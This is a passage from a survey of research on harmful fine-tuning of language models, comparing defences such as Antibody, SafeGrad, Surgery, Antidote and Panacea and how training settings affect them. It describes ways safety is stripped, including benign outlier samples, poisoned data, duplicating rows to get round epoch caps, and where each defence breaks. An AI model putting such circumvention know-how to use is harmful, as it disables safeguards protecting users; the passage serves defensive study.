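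Users may also have reason to want a higher learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) tested a range of learning rates on Llama-3.1-8B, with two epochs of training, and found that larger rates could improve performance on the new task but caused substantial losses in earlier abilities. A user who tests only the new task would not notice those losses.

### Gentler settings on harmless data

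Most users presumably upload nothing harmful, and for them the choice of settings can make a large difference. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instruction datasets while varying the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each step and so works like a larger batch. They measured attack success by keyword matching on 520 AdvBench prompts, and usefulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o grades answers to general questions out of 10.

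| Method | Dolly: attack success | Dolly: usefulness | Alpaca: attack success | Alpaca: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Best tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Default settings plus safety examples | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

Tuning alone did about as well as adding safety examples to the user's data. Attack success also fell on two other models trained on Dolly, from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3.

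A larger batch means fewer steps, which probably explains part of the improvement. One epoch on Dolly's 14,400 examples takes 900 steps with batches of 16, but only about 56 with batches of 256. Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs at the gentler settings so the model could catch up. But five epochs with the larger batches would still take only about 280 steps, and at the same learning rate a weight could move less than a third as far as in one epoch with batches of 16.

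The keyword test probably makes all these models look safer than they are. It counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a model could comply, mention that the act is illegal and still pass. GPT-4o ranked the methods in the same order when it graded the answers for harmfulness, which is reassuring. But on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, the tuned Llama-2 model still gave harmful answers 48.85% of the time, compared with 57.50% at default settings.

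Some harmless data did little or no damage even when the training settings weren't tuned. Attack success was 0% after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and 0.19% after training on 50,000. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled safety data more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but the similarity was so low that they doubt it explains the difference.

A bigger problem is that MT-Bench doesn't test whether the model learned anything from the user's data. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40 on MT-Bench before any fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on Alpaca and 3.36 after training on Dolly. The 5.38 for weight averaging on Alpaca is almost the same as the untouched model's score. The two teams' scores may not be exactly comparable, but they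 suggest that a model can do well on MT-Bench by hardly changing. A task like GSM8K would be a fairer test.

### Extra epochs at a low rate

Kim and colleagues also tested longer training on Dolly. At a learning rate of 5e-5, attack success was high early on and stayed high. At 2e-5, attack success fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs, while usefulness stayed about the same or improved. They think a lower learning rate lets the model settle in a more stable region, inside the safety basin.

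*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that compliance with harmful English prompts seldom changed much between one epoch of harmless data and three, because one epoch had already undone most of the safety training in some of the models. In other languages, extra epochs sometimes lowered compliance, and the suggested cause is that the models were losing the ability to answer properly. If compliance stays flat or falls over epochs, the model may therefore have stayed safe, had little safety left to lose, or been breaking down.

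### Averaging the weights

The last row of the table above comes from a method called an exponential moving average (EMA). Alongside the weights θₜ at step t, training keeps a second set, θ_EMA, and updates it with

θ_EMA,ₜ = η θ_EMA,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

where η is a number between 0 and 1 (here it is not the learning rate). The average starts at the original weights, and a larger η makes it follow the training more slowly. Kim and colleagues intend it to smooth out abrupt changes and keep some of the original model's safety, without any safety data.

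With the average updated at every step, attack success on Dolly was 10.19% for η = 0.01, 2.70% for η = 0.25 and 0% for η = 0.4, but usefulness dropped to 3.29 at η = 0.4. With updates only every ten steps, attack success was 12.69%. A plain penalty on weight changes did much worse, with 14.42% on Dolly and no improvement on Alpaca. For the same 2.70% result, the paper lists η as 0.1 in its description of the set-up but as 0.25 in the ablation.

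The formula doesn't easily explain such a large effect. After t steps, the original weights make up a share of ηᵗ of the average. With η = 0.25, that share is less than a millionth after ten steps, and a run on Dolly lasts for hundreds. About 98% of the average comes from the last three steps, so the averaged model should be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned one. If training instead continued from the average each time, every step would be a quarter shorter, which is a modest cut in the learning rate. A direct pull towards the original weights at every step could have a much stronger effect, but the published formula doesn't include one. The result may well be real, but anyone who wants to use the method should check the code first.

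### Harmless examples that do unusual damage

Random harmless data is the easiest case for gentle settings. Guan and colleagues searched Dolly and Alpaca for the examples most likely to damage safety. They looked for outliers, which they define as examples with an unusually large gradient. For an example z with an answer of n tokens, the score is

log(‖g(z)‖² + 1) + log(n + 1)

where g(z) is the gradient that z produces in the aligned model. The second term is there because the first alone picks mostly answers of a few words, and a model trained on those gives answers too short to be of much use to an attacker.

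On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.18 before training, 1.21 after training on 100 random examples from Dolly, and 3.71 after training on the 100 Dolly examples with the highest selection scores. It scored 3.55 after training on openly harmful examples. Moderation tools flagged few of the selected examples, since they contain nothing harmful.

With these examples, harm rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 5e-5, so Guan and colleagues suggest a conservative rate as a simple mitigation. When they mixed 1% of such examples into 2,000 from Dolly, smaller batches led to much more harm. This is a problem for users whose hardware can't handle large batches.

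A higher learning rate can sometimes make a model less harmful. Guan and colleagues took models they had already damaged with the selected examples and trained them further on clinical questions and answers. Harm declined more sharply at higher learning rates in this second stage. They attribute this to the model forgetting the earlier damage, just as it would otherwise have forgotten its safety training.

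### Why these results may not hold for poisoned data

Harmless examples mostly damage safety as a side effect, which smaller updates can limit, whereas harmful examples train the model directly not to refuse, starting with the first update. The user's task and the harmful answers also share one learning rate, so a rate high enough to teach the task may well teach the harmful answers too.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama-2 and Mistral lost some safety after harmless training on GSM8K, SST2 and code, and lost more when the same datasets included harmful samples. In a more extreme attack, Qi and colleagues broke Llama-2's safety in five training steps. Any limit on settings that still allowed useful training would also allow five steps.

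A low learning rate can sometimes protect a model even from poisoned data. In the PATCHER tests with LoRA, even the undefended model stayed safe at a rate of 1e-5, though not at 5e-5. But at the safe rate, the PATCHER model learned much less mathematics with LoRA than when training all of its weights at the same rate. A provider would also have to find the safe rate separately for each model and training method. In *Antidote*, which also used LoRA, 1e-5 was already far too high.

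### What hosted services let users set

Researchers often leave the hyper-parameters to the provider, but the big services give users some control over them. AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* lists the limits for Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Google and OpenAI let users multiply the company's recommended learning rate, as described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*.

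| Models | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | 1 to 5, default 2 | 1e-6 to 1e-4, default 1e-5 | Not adjustable |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 on Bedrock | 1 to 10, default 5 | 5e-6 to 0.1, default 1e-4 | Fixed at 1 |
| Gemini | Adjustable, default depends on the data | Multiplier, default 1 | Not adjustable |
| OpenAI models | Adjustable, automatic default | Multiplier, automatic default | Adjustable, automatic default |

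Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same three settings as OpenAI, also with automatic defaults. Bedrock's reference also still lists limits for Claude 3, including a learning rate multiplier between 0.1 and 2. But according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, Claude 3 Haiku reached end of life on Bedrock on September 10, 2026, so customers can no longer choose it. Tessl's list of fine-tuning services, mentioned earlier, seems out of date on this point.

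Bedrock's limits for Llama are too loose to protect anything, because they allow learning rates up to 0.1. That is 100 times the highest rate in *Antidote* and would probably ruin the model. At the default settings, with a batch size of 1, five epochs on 5,000 examples take 25,000 steps at 1e-4, compared with about 20,000 steps at the same rate in *Antidote*'s default run. Small batches give noisier gradients, so the extra steps may not move the weights any further. Still, the setting at which Vaccine and RepNoise failed is close to what an ordinary Bedrock customer would get by default.

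Nova's limits are tighter, but they still allow five epochs at a learning rate of 1e-4. In *Antidote*, Vaccine and RepNoise had slightly higher harmful scores than SFT at those settings. *Antidote* tested a different model, so the result is only a rough guide to how Nova would behave. Nova's default warm-up is ten steps, the same as the one constrained SFT relies on, but users can set it to zero.

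The companies' advice on these settings mostly concerns quality, stability and cost. AWS warns that a higher learning rate may make training unstable. Google Cloud recommends keeping the defaults for the first job because they gave the best output in its benchmarks. OpenAI tells users to add one or two epochs if the model doesn't follow the training data closely enough, which it says is more common in tasks with a single right answer, such as classification. It suggests a higher learning rate multiplier if training doesn't converge. By this advice, the usual adjustments are small, and few users would need close to 20 epochs.

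Users can easily get around a cap on epochs by duplicating data in the training file. Copying every row ten times turns one epoch into ten. A provider that wanted to limit how far a model could move would have to limit both the learning rate and the total number of steps. That would make attacks harder and protect careless users with clean data, but it would also constrain people with large datasets or long reasoning examples, who have good reasons to train for longer.

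Services that tune open models often give users more freedom. Google Cloud, for example, lets users enter an exact learning rate only for open models. *From research to production*, a guide to this service, reproduces a published recipe for mathematics using full-parameter training for three epochs at 2e-5. The guide presents this as an ordinary job, but the learning rate is twice the one PATCHER simulates. In PATCHER's own tests, that increase was enough to double attack success.

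### Open weights

Nobody can cap the training settings once a user has downloaded the weights. Gentle settings and weight averaging still help well-meaning users of open models, but only if those users choose them or their training software uses them by default. Large batches are hard to fit on cheap hardware, but gradient accumulation has much the same effect without the extra memory. In tests by Kim and colleagues, more accumulation lowered attack success on both Llama models while usefulness stayed about the same.

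## Limiting what harmful examples teach during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally applies the same learning rate to harmful examples and the user's task, but several newer defences try to separate their effects. Antibody weights each example individually, which works like giving each one its own learning rate. SafeGrad and a chance-constrained method edit each update before applying it, and Surgery penalises an attention pattern that its developers link to harmful answers.

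### Antibody: a flat harmful loss

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, begin with the safety training. They look for weights θ at which the loss on harmful answers, L_harm, is flat, and measure the lack of flatness by

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(θ′), over all θ′ within distance ρ of θ

L_sharp is the largest drop in harmful loss that a small change to the weights can achieve. The goal is to find, among the weights that minimise L_sharp, those with the lowest loss on safe answers, L_align. The ideal result is a high plateau in harmful loss, where the model is bad at producing harmful answers and small changes to its weights don't make it better at producing them.

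In practice, they estimate the minimum with one harmful step of length 0.1, which makes L_sharp the same as the penalty in Booster. The main difference is that Booster multiplies the penalty by a constant, while Antibody recalculates the multiplier at every step:

λₜ = max(0, 5 − (∇L_sharp · ∇L_align) / ‖∇L_sharp‖²)

When the two gradients are at right angles, λₜ is 5, Booster's default. It falls when the safety training is already flattening the harmful loss and rises when the two gradients conflict. Using this changing multiplier lowered Booster's harmful score on AGNEWS, the news classification task, from 15.9 to 9.0.

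The full alignment objective adds a third term:

L_align(θ) + λₜ L_sharp(θ) + 0.05 L_refusal(θ_pert)

Here θ_pert is the weights after the harmful step, and L_refusal is the model's error on stock refusals such as "I cannot fulfill your request". This term trains the model to keep refusing after a little harmful training, which the fine-tuning stage relies on.

### Weighting the examples in a batch

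Even small harmful gradients can add up over thousands of steps, so Antibody also changes the fine-tuning. For a question xᵢ with answer yᵢ in the user's data, it computes the score

rᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(y_r | xᵢ)]

where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer and y_r is a stock refusal. An aligned model should give a refusal a fairly high probability after a harmful question and a very low one after a mathematics problem, so harmful examples should score lower. Antibody turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 across the batch:

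wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

It then multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. The default temperature τ is 1, which makes the weights very sensitive to the scores. In a made-up batch of 16 with three harmful examples, ordinary training gives those three 19% of the total weight. If every harmless example scores 4 and every harmful one scores −1, their share drops to about 0.2%. If the harmful scores rise to 2, their share rises to 3%.

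### When the weights are wrong

Antibody gives a harmless example a low weight if the aligned model is inclined to refuse it. A company might train a model to label abusive messages, or a hospital might train one to answer questions about overdoses. Antibody could nearly ignore the examples these users care about, and this might not show in overall accuracy if such examples are a small part of the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on film reviews, news, mathematics and general instructions, which don't test this problem well.

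The score depends on the probability the model already gives the answer, so training can also favour tasks the model can nearly do over the difficult ones it most needs to learn. The score also depends on the answer's length. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the log-probability is about −0.2 for a one-token answer and −22 for a 100-token answer. With τ = 1, the short answer would get practically all the weight. The paper assumes answers of similar length, and the published formula has no correction for length.

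Adding the weights to the flatness penalty lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 16.0% to 13.8%, but it also cut the harmful score from 13.0 to 4.4. The refusal term brought accuracy back up to 15.1% and cut the harmful score to 1.2. Undefended SFT had an accuracy of 10.9% and a harmful score of 23.9, so Antibody did better than no defence on both measures in this test.

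An attacker could also exploit the weights. Because they always add up to 1, a batch of only harmful examples still trains the model at full strength. The obedient-agent conversations described earlier would probably get normal weights, since they contain nothing an aligned model would refuse. Nguyen and colleagues did test 100 harmful examples from a different source than the defence data, and most still scored well below the harmless ones.

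### The sweep against Booster

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, in batches of 16. By default, they trained for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. When they increased the epochs from 10 to 100, Booster's harmful score rose considerably, while Antibody's stayed below 10. When they raised the learning rate, Booster's score rose quickly, and Antibody's began to rise markedly at 1e-4. They acknowledge that Antibody is not robust to large learning rates.

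Weighting could keep working over longer training because its effect can reinforce itself. As the model learns the user's task, the harmless answers become more likely and their scores rise. The harmful examples then get an even smaller share of the weight, so the model learns mostly from the harmless data in extra epochs. The measured scores of the harmless and harmful examples were further apart after fine-tuning than before, which fits this explanation.

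The alignment stage alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Adding Antibody's refusal term, but not its weights, to Booster lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples. With 2,500 examples, and therefore more steps, the score was higher with the term (48.5) than without it (44.5).

At a high learning rate, the same feedback can instead weaken refusals. Antibody calculates each example's weight before each step, using a model that still refuses. If one large step makes refusals less likely, harmful examples score higher in the next batch, get more weight and weaken refusals further. A large step can also move the model off the plateau, which the safety training checked only a short distance around the aligned model's parameters.

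The epoch sweep is the milder test, though. At a rate of 1e-5, 100 epochs take about 6,250 steps, so a trained weight can move by at most about 0.06, while 20 epochs at 1e-4 allow about 0.13. This may be part of why Antibody looks better at handling extra epochs. The sweep results also don't include accuracy, so we can't tell how much the model learned at each setting.

Antibody did not always withstand 100 epochs either. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, for 100 epochs by default. In a single run, the harmful scores were 11.4 for Lisa, 24.2 for Antibody, 36.9 for Booster and 39.5 for SFT. One possible reason is that answers to open-ended questions look more like harmful answers than answers to mathematics problems do, which would make harmful and harmless examples harder to tell apart.

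Booster is also a fairly weak baseline, because it does nothing during fine-tuning. Combining it with Lisa covers both stages, as Antibody does. At the default settings, the combination had an average harmful score of 1.8 on three tasks with Llama-2-7B, against 1.3 for Antibody, and its accuracy was almost three points lower than Antibody's. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination's average harmful score was 2.7, against 4.7 for Antibody. The sweep did not include the combination.

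### SafeGrad: removing the conflicting part of an update

SafeGrad doesn't need to work out which examples are harmful. At each step, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute one gradient on the user's batch, g_user, and another on safety data, g_align. If g_user · g_align is negative, following the user's gradient would make the model less safe, so they replace it with

g′_user = g_user − [(g_user · g_align) / ‖g_align‖²] g_align

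This method removes the part of the user's gradient that points against the safety gradient, giving g′_user. It then adds the safety gradient, g_align, so the final update uses g′_user + ρ g_align, with ρ = 1 by default. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the aligned model, which measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens have changed.

SafeGrad worked well in the original tests, which used LoRA of rank 8, a learning rate of 1e-5, 10 epochs and 1,000 examples. On SST2, the film-review task, raising the harmful share from 5% to 25% increased Gemma-3-4B's harmful score from 3.3 to 4.2 with SafeGrad, compared with 13.1 to 44.5 with Lisa. Yi and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate or the number of epochs, but they tracked one run with 25% harmful data, and its harmful score stayed low throughout.

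SafeGrad removes only a small part of the gradient. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 with clean data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. Even then, the projection removes less than 3% of the gradient's squared length. Much of the protection may therefore come from adding g_align to every update. The choice of safety loss also matters a lot. With only ten safety examples, and with the projection in both cases, the KL loss gave a harmful score of 4.6 and an ordinary SFT loss gave 31.5. Testing the KL loss without the projection would show how much the projection adds.

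The calculation behind SafeGrad also suggests why a high learning rate could defeat it. After the projection, a plain gradient step of size η changes the safety loss by about

−ηρ‖g_align‖² + (η²/2) dᵀHd

where d is the final update and H describes the curvature of the safety loss. The first term always lowers the loss. SafeGrad ignores the second, which can raise it. Multiplying the learning rate by ten makes the first term ten times as large and the second a hundred times as large. If the run is also ten times shorter, so that the model can travel equally far, the total error is still about ten times larger. Many small steps should therefore be safer than a few large ones, because SafeGrad can recompute the safety gradient more often along the way.

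The AdamW optimiser weakens the guarantee even at low learning rates, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the safety gradient g_align is (1, 1) and the projected user gradient is (2, −2), so the two are at right angles. If AdamW divides the first number of the user gradient by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, the update becomes (0.5, −2), which conflicts with g_align again.

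### Bounding how many safety examples get worse

An average safety loss can hide serious failures. If 95 of 100 safety examples don't change and the loss on each of the other five rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.1. *Beyond Average Safety* instead proposes a chance constraint, which limits the share of safety examples that get worse by more than a set amount:

share of examples with Δᵢ > τ ≤ α

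Δᵢ is the rise in loss on safety example i since the start of fine-tuning. The default settings are τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. Counting examples gives no usable gradient, because the count jumps when an example crosses the threshold, so the method uses a smoother and stricter condition:

g(θ) = average of max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0) − α ≤ 0

With the default β of 10, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to 10Δᵢ. The condition then requires the average of Δᵢ, counting any improvement as zero, to be at most 0.005. So in the main experiments the method does limit an average, but the limit is very tight and gains on some examples can't cancel losses on others. The method also gives equal weight to every example that has got worse, however slightly, so it doesn't concentrate on the worst failures.

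At each step, the method finds the direction d closest to the ordinary fine-tuning direction that satisfies

∇g · d ≤ −κg

If the ordinary direction already satisfies this condition, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the method adds just enough of −∇g to satisfy the condition. It sets κ to 1 divided by the learning rate, so a step that needs correcting should bring g back to about 0. This adjusts the correction to the learning rate, but the method, like SafeGrad, ignores curvature and assumes plain gradient steps. It also estimates g from a batch of only ten safety examples.

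The main test is harsh because half of the 1,000 examples are harmful. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, averaged over three seeds. Antibody has its own safety training, so it started from a harmful score of 20.4, while SafeGrad, Lisa, AsFT and the chance constraint started from 35.0.

| Method | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, ordinary alignment | 35.0 | 17.0% |
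| SFT | 63.7 | 63.3% |
| Booster | 71.5 | 42.7% |
| Lisa | 53.2 | 29.0% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 13.8% |
| Antibody | 51.9 | 38.3% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0 | 26.7% |

The chance constraint kept the model about as safe as before, but the model learned little. Its accuracy was slightly below the 28.0% that the original Qwen model had before the researchers' own safety training. With 5% harmful data, the chance constraint had a harmful score of 38.6 and an accuracy of 39.5%, while SafeGrad had a harmful score of 41.5 and an accuracy of 62.3%. Many providers would accept a harmful score about 3 points higher in exchange for about 23 points more accuracy.

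Antibody did much worse here than in its original tests, and its harmful score rose by more than 30 points. The larger share of harmful data probably explains some of this. The comparison also set the refusal term's strength to 1, although Nguyen and colleagues had found that 0.05 worked best. It set Lisa's penalty strength to 0.01, which was too weak to help in Lisa's own experiments. On the classification tasks, where the correct answer is a word or two, Antibody's harmful score rose by only 4 to 7 points on the same model. This fits the concern about length, because short answers get high scores, which leaves harmful examples with almost no weight.

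Every fine-tuning run in *Beyond Average Safety* used a learning rate of 1e-5 and 20 epochs. The paper varies only the share of harmful data and the constraint's settings, so it provides no evidence that the chance constraint would hold at a higher rate or over a longer run. Its negative results are more useful, because a defence that already fails at 1e-5 with half the data harmful is unlikely to do better when the same attack uses a higher learning rate.

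### Surgery: attention sinks

A language model uses many attention heads, each of which determines how much every token draws on other tokens. Heads often direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, define a head's sink value as the average attention that the other tokens pay to the sink. For head h, they then compute the sink divergence

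d_h = sink value on harmful answers − sink value on refusals

During fine-tuning, they minimise

task loss + λ × average over heads of max(d_h, 0)

with λ = 300. The penalty pushes each head to pay the sink no more attention on harmful answers than on refusals. It uses the provider's own harmful and safe examples, so it never has to judge the user's data.

The evidence for a special link between sinks and harm is fairly weak. In a model trained with Lisa, the number of heads with a positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580, out of about 1,000, when the harmful share of the data rose from 0 to 50%. Liu and colleagues also switched off groups of heads, but they describe the result in contradictory ways, once as making the model safer and once as making it more harmful. They also tested a similar penalty on the size of each head's activations, which did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B, with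 a harmful score of 9.4 against 8.9 for Surgery. Surgery's benefit may therefore come from a more general difference between how the model processes harmful answers and refusals.

The Surgery paper compares several defences at different learning rates. Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs on 1,000 GSM8K examples, 10% of them harmful. Each table cell gives the harmful score, followed by accuracy.

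| Method | 5e-7 | 5e-6 (default) | 5e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.8 (47.7%) | 27.6 (64.7%) | 43.2 (8.7%) |
| Lisa | 13.7 (58.9%) | 14.8 (69.5%) | 27.9 (14.7%) |
| SafeGrad | 14.6 (27.7%) | 18.5 (65.3%) | 22.7 (8.7%) |
| Constrained SFT | 13.9 (51.5%) | 17.6 (67.6%) | 29.3 (6.2%) |
| AsFT | 15.3 (27.5%) | 16.1 (68.2%) | 19.3 (71.7%) |
| Surgery | 1.5 (19.4%) | 8.9 (68.5%) | 23.3 (6.2%) |

Surgery was clearly the best at the default learning rate. At 5e-5, its harmful score more than doubled, but most of the models could no longer do mathematics, so no user would choose that rate here. A better test would use rates between 5e-6 and 5e-5 at which the models remain useful, but Liu and colleagues tried none.

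Liu and colleagues write that every method got worse at a learning rate of 5e-5, but at that rate AsFT had its best accuracy and the lowest harmful score of any method. A penalty on distance from the aligned model could plausibly keep large steps from damaging the model, but this is one result and could be an error.

Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of epochs when testing Surgery, but they did increase the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples, which took five times as many steps. Surgery's harmful score stayed between 8 and 10. SFT's score barely changed either, at 24.4 and 24.1, so the longer run was not a stronger attack.

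### How demanding the settings were

The next table lists the farthest a single trained weight could move in each paper's tests, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Method | Training | Learning rates | Epochs | Largest possible movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | LoRA | 1e-5, with a sweep that includes 1e-4 | 20, with a sweep from 10 to 100 | About 0.13 at 1e-4 |
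| SafeGrad | LoRA | 1e-5 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance constraint | LoRA | 1e-5 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Surgery | Full-parameter | 5e-7, 5e-6 and 5e-5 | 5 | 0.025 at 5e-5 |

Vaccine and RepNoise did no better than SFT in *Antidote*'s default run, which allows a movement of about 2. That is roughly 16 times the limit at which Antibody's harmful score was already rising, and 100 times the limit in the chance-constrained tests.

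## Repairing the model after fine-tuning

A provider can also fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and repair it before deployment. The repair is applied to the finished weights, so it doesn't have to withstand the fine-tuning. If harmful answers depend on certain weights, the provider can change those weights without knowing how many epochs produced them. Huang and colleagues therefore call their repair method, Antidote, "agnostic" to the training settings, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also describes it as largely insensitive to them. The provider can also test each model first and repair only the unsafe ones.

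This argument is incomplete because the training settings still affect how much damage there is to repair, even if the repair procedure does not need them as an input.

### How Antidote works

Antidote uses ordinary SFT for both alignment and fine-tuning, then prunes the model once, which means setting some of its weights to zero. It chooses them with the Wanda score, which other researchers developed for compressing models. For weight j, the score is

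|wⱼ| × average over the examples of ‖Xⱼ‖

where Xⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of that input. A weight scores highly if it is large and also receives large inputs. Compression removes the lowest-scoring weights because the model hardly uses them. Antidote computes the scores on 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers and removes the highest-scoring weights.

Here is a made-up example with five weights:

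| Weight | Value | Average input size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | −0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| E | −0.05 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

If the provider prunes 20% of the weights, B becomes zero and the other four stay unchanged. Ranking by size alone would remove D instead. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the whole step took between two and three minutes on one H100 graphics card.

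*AntiDote*, with a capital D (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026), is an alignment-stage defence for open weights, closer to TAR than to Antidote. It trains a second network to generate harmful LoRA matrices, and trains the model to stay safe when those matrices are added.

### Does the repair depend on the training settings?

Huang and colleagues tested Antidote in the same GSM8K sweeps as the four earlier defences. The table compares the repaired model with the SFT model before repair.

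| Fine-tuning | Harmful score after repair | Reduction in harmful score | Accuracy after repair | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs at 1e-7 | 53.5 | −0.7 | 4.1% | 0.2 |
| 20 epochs at 1e-6 | 61.8 | 8.5 | 11.2% | 2.8 |
| 20 epochs at 1e-5 | 65.6 | 14.5 | 17.5% | 5.6 |
| 20 epochs at 1e-4 | 65.3 | 12.5 | 16.1% | 5.8 |
| 20 epochs at 1e-3 | 68.8 | 11.0 | 20.4% | 2.9 |
| 1 epoch at 1e-4 | 61.5 | 15.0 | 13.6% | 7.4 |
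| 5 epochs at 1e-4 | 66.8 | 12.1 | 17.8% | 8.0 |
| 10 epochs at 1e-4 | 66.6 | 13.3 | 19.8% | 6.7 |
| 40 epochs at 1e-4 | 63.6 | 15.1 | 13.9% | 10.7 |

The harmful score after repair still rises by 15 points between the lowest and highest learning rates, so Antidote does not always return the model to the same level of safety. But at rates of 1e-5 and above, it lowers the score by 11 to 15 points, regardless of the exact rate or the number of epochs. This undoes about half of the damage, since the undefended model's score rises from about 53 to about 80.

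The number of epochs has no clear effect on the harmful score, which stays between 61.5 and 66.8. But accuracy on the user's task falls from 19.8% at 10 epochs to 13.9% at 40, about the same as after a single epoch. Most of this fall comes from the pruning, since the SFT model lost only about two points over the same range.

At equal accuracy, Antidote reduces the harmful score more than lowering the learning rate does, which most of the earlier defences failed to do. At about 14% accuracy, the SFT model's harmful score was 70.3, while Antidote's was 61.5 after one epoch and 63.6 after 40. At about 20% accuracy, Antidote scored 66.6 after 10 epochs and 68.8 at the highest learning rate, compared with 76.5 for an SFT model with 21.0% accuracy. This lead of roughly seven to ten points is larger than Lisa's, though it also comes from single runs.

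### Does Antidote find harmful weights?

On SST2, the film-review task, pruning more weights made the model safer but less accurate. Before pruning, it had a harmful score of 79.4 and an accuracy of 95.2%.

| Share pruned | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6 | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7 | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6 | 93.4% |
| 15% | 58.9 | 91.1% |
| 25% | 57.0 | 80.1% |

The paper gives the default share as 20%, but its main SST2 results are identical to those in the 10% row, so those runs probably used 10%. For GSM8K, Huang and colleagues pruned only 5%.

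They attribute the improvement to removing "harmful parameters", but the data used to score the parameters hardly matters. Across four poison ratios, the average harmful score was 67.4 when Wanda scores were computed on harmful data and 68.5 when they were computed on harmless data. With no data at all, the Wanda score is just the size of the weight, and pruning by size gave a harmful score of 72.1. Using 1,000 harmful examples lowered it to 69.3, and using 5,000 gave no further improvement. If the unpruned model scored 79.4 here too, removing the largest weights accounts for about seven points of the ten-point reduction.

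One possible reason is that weights with high scores on harmful text are mostly the ones the model uses for any text. The pruning may also have covered only the LoRA matrices, because zeroing the highest-scoring tenth of all the weights in a language model would normally ruin it. In that case, removing large entries would partly undo the fine-tuning regardless of which data was used to rank them, and the model would lose some of the mathematical ability the user had trained it for.

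Antidote can follow a defence from an earlier stage. Averaged over three poison ratios on SST2, the harmful score was 63.4 for Antidote alone, 61.0 with Vaccine beforehand and 61.2 with Lisa beforehand. Adding Vaccine did not reduce accuracy, while adding Lisa reduced it by 0.7 points. Using all three gave a harmful score of 62.7, so the gains from Vaccine and Lisa are not additive, though differences this small could be partly chance.

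### Why random noise can make a model safer

An even cruder repair led Wang and colleagues to Panacea. They added random Gaussian noise to the weights of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and found that stronger noise raised the model's loss on harmful answers and lowered its harmful score. But the noise also destroyed the model's ability to do the user's task, and at the strongest setting its accuracy on GSM8K was 0.7%.

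Fine-tuning on mixed data ends at weights where the losses on the task and on harmful answers are both low, so adding random noise to those weights will usually raise both. The harmful behaviour may be especially easy to disturb because, as noted earlier, it emerged only near the end of the SFT run. At high noise, harmful answers may become rarer only because the model can no longer write a usable answer of any kind.

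This looks like the reverse of the safety-basin experiments, in which random changes made aligned models comply with harmful requests. The two results are compatible if noise tends to disrupt the model's current behaviour, whether that is refusing or complying.

### Panacea: a step up the harmful loss

Panacea replaces the random noise with a calculated change, ε. Its objective is

max over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of λ [h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w)

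where g is the loss on the user's data and h is the loss on the provider's own harmful examples. The first part rewards weights from which a change of length ρ can raise the harmful loss a lot, and the second part keeps the user's task loss low. Treating h as a straight line near w, as Vaccine does with its loss, gives the best change:

ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

At each training step, Panacea computes ε and then updates the weights:

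w ← w − η [∇g(w) − λ (∇h(w + ε) − ∇h(w))]

When training with Panacea ends, the provider adds the last perturbation ε to the weights and deploys the result. Adding ε is a step that increases the harmful loss. Booster takes a similar step that decreases the harmful loss, but only to simulate an attack.

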